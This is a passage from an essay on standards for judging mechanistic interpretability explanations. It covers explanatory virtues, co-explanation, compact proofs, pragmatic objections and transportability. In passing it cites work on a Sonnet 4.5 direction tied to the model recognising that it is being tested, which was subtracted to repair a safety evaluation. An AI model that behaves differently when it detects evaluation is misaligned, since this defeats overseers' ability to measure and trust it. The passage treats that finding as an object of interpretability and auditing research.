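Careful studies can give inconsistent explanations of the same model, as Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) did for a model trained on an algorithmic task. According to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a third study found that both were partly right but their experimental methods made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism long after a paper appears.

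Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), offer criteria for choosing between rivals. Their definition of a mechanistic explanation decides only which candidates are eligible. Among these, they prefer explanations with more "explanatory virtues", which are properties that they take to be signs of truth. The virtues come from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science:

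- On the Bayesian account, a good explanation makes the observations probable, gives precise predictions and connects different observations.
- Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful explanation also succeeds on observations that nobody had when they proposed it.
- David Deutsch asks that an explanation be hard to vary, so that people can't easily adjust it to fit any awkward result.
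- The nomological account favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of the virtues a mathematical definition. The one they call co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one by one. For two observations it is

log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose that, under explanation E, a model fails at two tasks whenever one shared head is faulty, and the head is faulty with a probability of 0.5. Each failure then has a probability of 0.5, and so do both together. If two unrelated faults caused the failures instead, both would occur with a probability of only 0.25. The ratio of 0.5 to 0.25 is 2, so E scores one bit.

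These criteria require more than causal evidence provides. A researcher could test every connection in a circuit and still have an account that is complicated, covers only one task and follows from no general principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give circuit research good ratings for accuracy and falsifiability but poor ones for co-explanation and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Induction heads do better, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks.

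Researchers' most promising candidate for testing an explanation of a model is the compact proof, which uses the explanation to prove a minimum level of accuracy for the model. Anyone can prove the accuracy of a small network trained on modular addition by running it on every possible input, but a good explanation of its algorithm should allow a shorter proof of a similar result. Researchers do not yet know how to get useful compact proofs for much larger models.

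The virtues can also favour a false explanation. Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying, which is simpler and more unified than the two paths that researchers found. Simplicity is therefore a better guide among accounts that have already passed tests on the network. Even then, it may not be enough to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* objects that two explanations can be mirror images of each other. For example, if either of two identical heads is sufficient for a behaviour, an account that names the first is exactly as simple, accurate and general as one that names the second.

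*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses a shorter list of standards: falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. It applies them to four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and rates none as meeting all three.

### Whether the standards ask too much

Researchers who favour the pragmatic approach could accept all of this and reply that it misses the purpose of their work. The Sonnet 4.5 finding establishes only a causal role, yet it helped repair a safety evaluation that no longer worked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the field's useful results have come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". If a method predicts or controls a model well enough for its purpose, finding the full mechanism may not be worth the effort.

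Mechanists require less than this objection suggests. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) accept that even the gas law, which adds nothing to a constitutive explanation, can help explain why a particular balloon popped when someone heated it. They also deny that a model has to include every detail of a mechanism, or that more detail always makes it more explanatory. On their view, the direction in Sonnet 4.5 can help explain why the model behaved differently after researchers subtracted it, but it is not a sufficient account of how the model recognises tests.

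Joshi and colleagues, in a different reply, accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory work but point out that many successes have not held up in new cases. Some edits to a model's knowledge disappear when a user rephrases the question, and probes and steering directions often become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The DeepMind team was similarly disappointed by its classifiers built on sparse features.

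This can happen when two properties go together in the training examples. Suppose researchers look for an "honesty" direction using honest answers that are all formal and dishonest ones that are all casual. The direction they find may track formality instead of honesty. It would still pass every test with the same pattern, but fail on an honest answer in casual language. Researchers could check for this by varying honesty and formality separately.

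A pragmatist could say that this only calls for a wider range of tests, which is a good answer when researchers can guess which differences will matter. But nobody can test a model in advance on every situation it will meet. Causal knowledge doesn't guarantee success either. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may identify and validate a mechanism and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

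Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers can use causal structure to judge when to expect a success to carry over. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory, called transportability, that gives conditions under which a causal effect in one setting will also hold in another. To apply it, researchers have to know what the effect depends on and which of those things differ in the new setting. An auditor who wants to use Anthropic's technique on a later Claude model would have to check whether the direction still represents the model's recognition of tests, and whether the same downstream components still respond to it.
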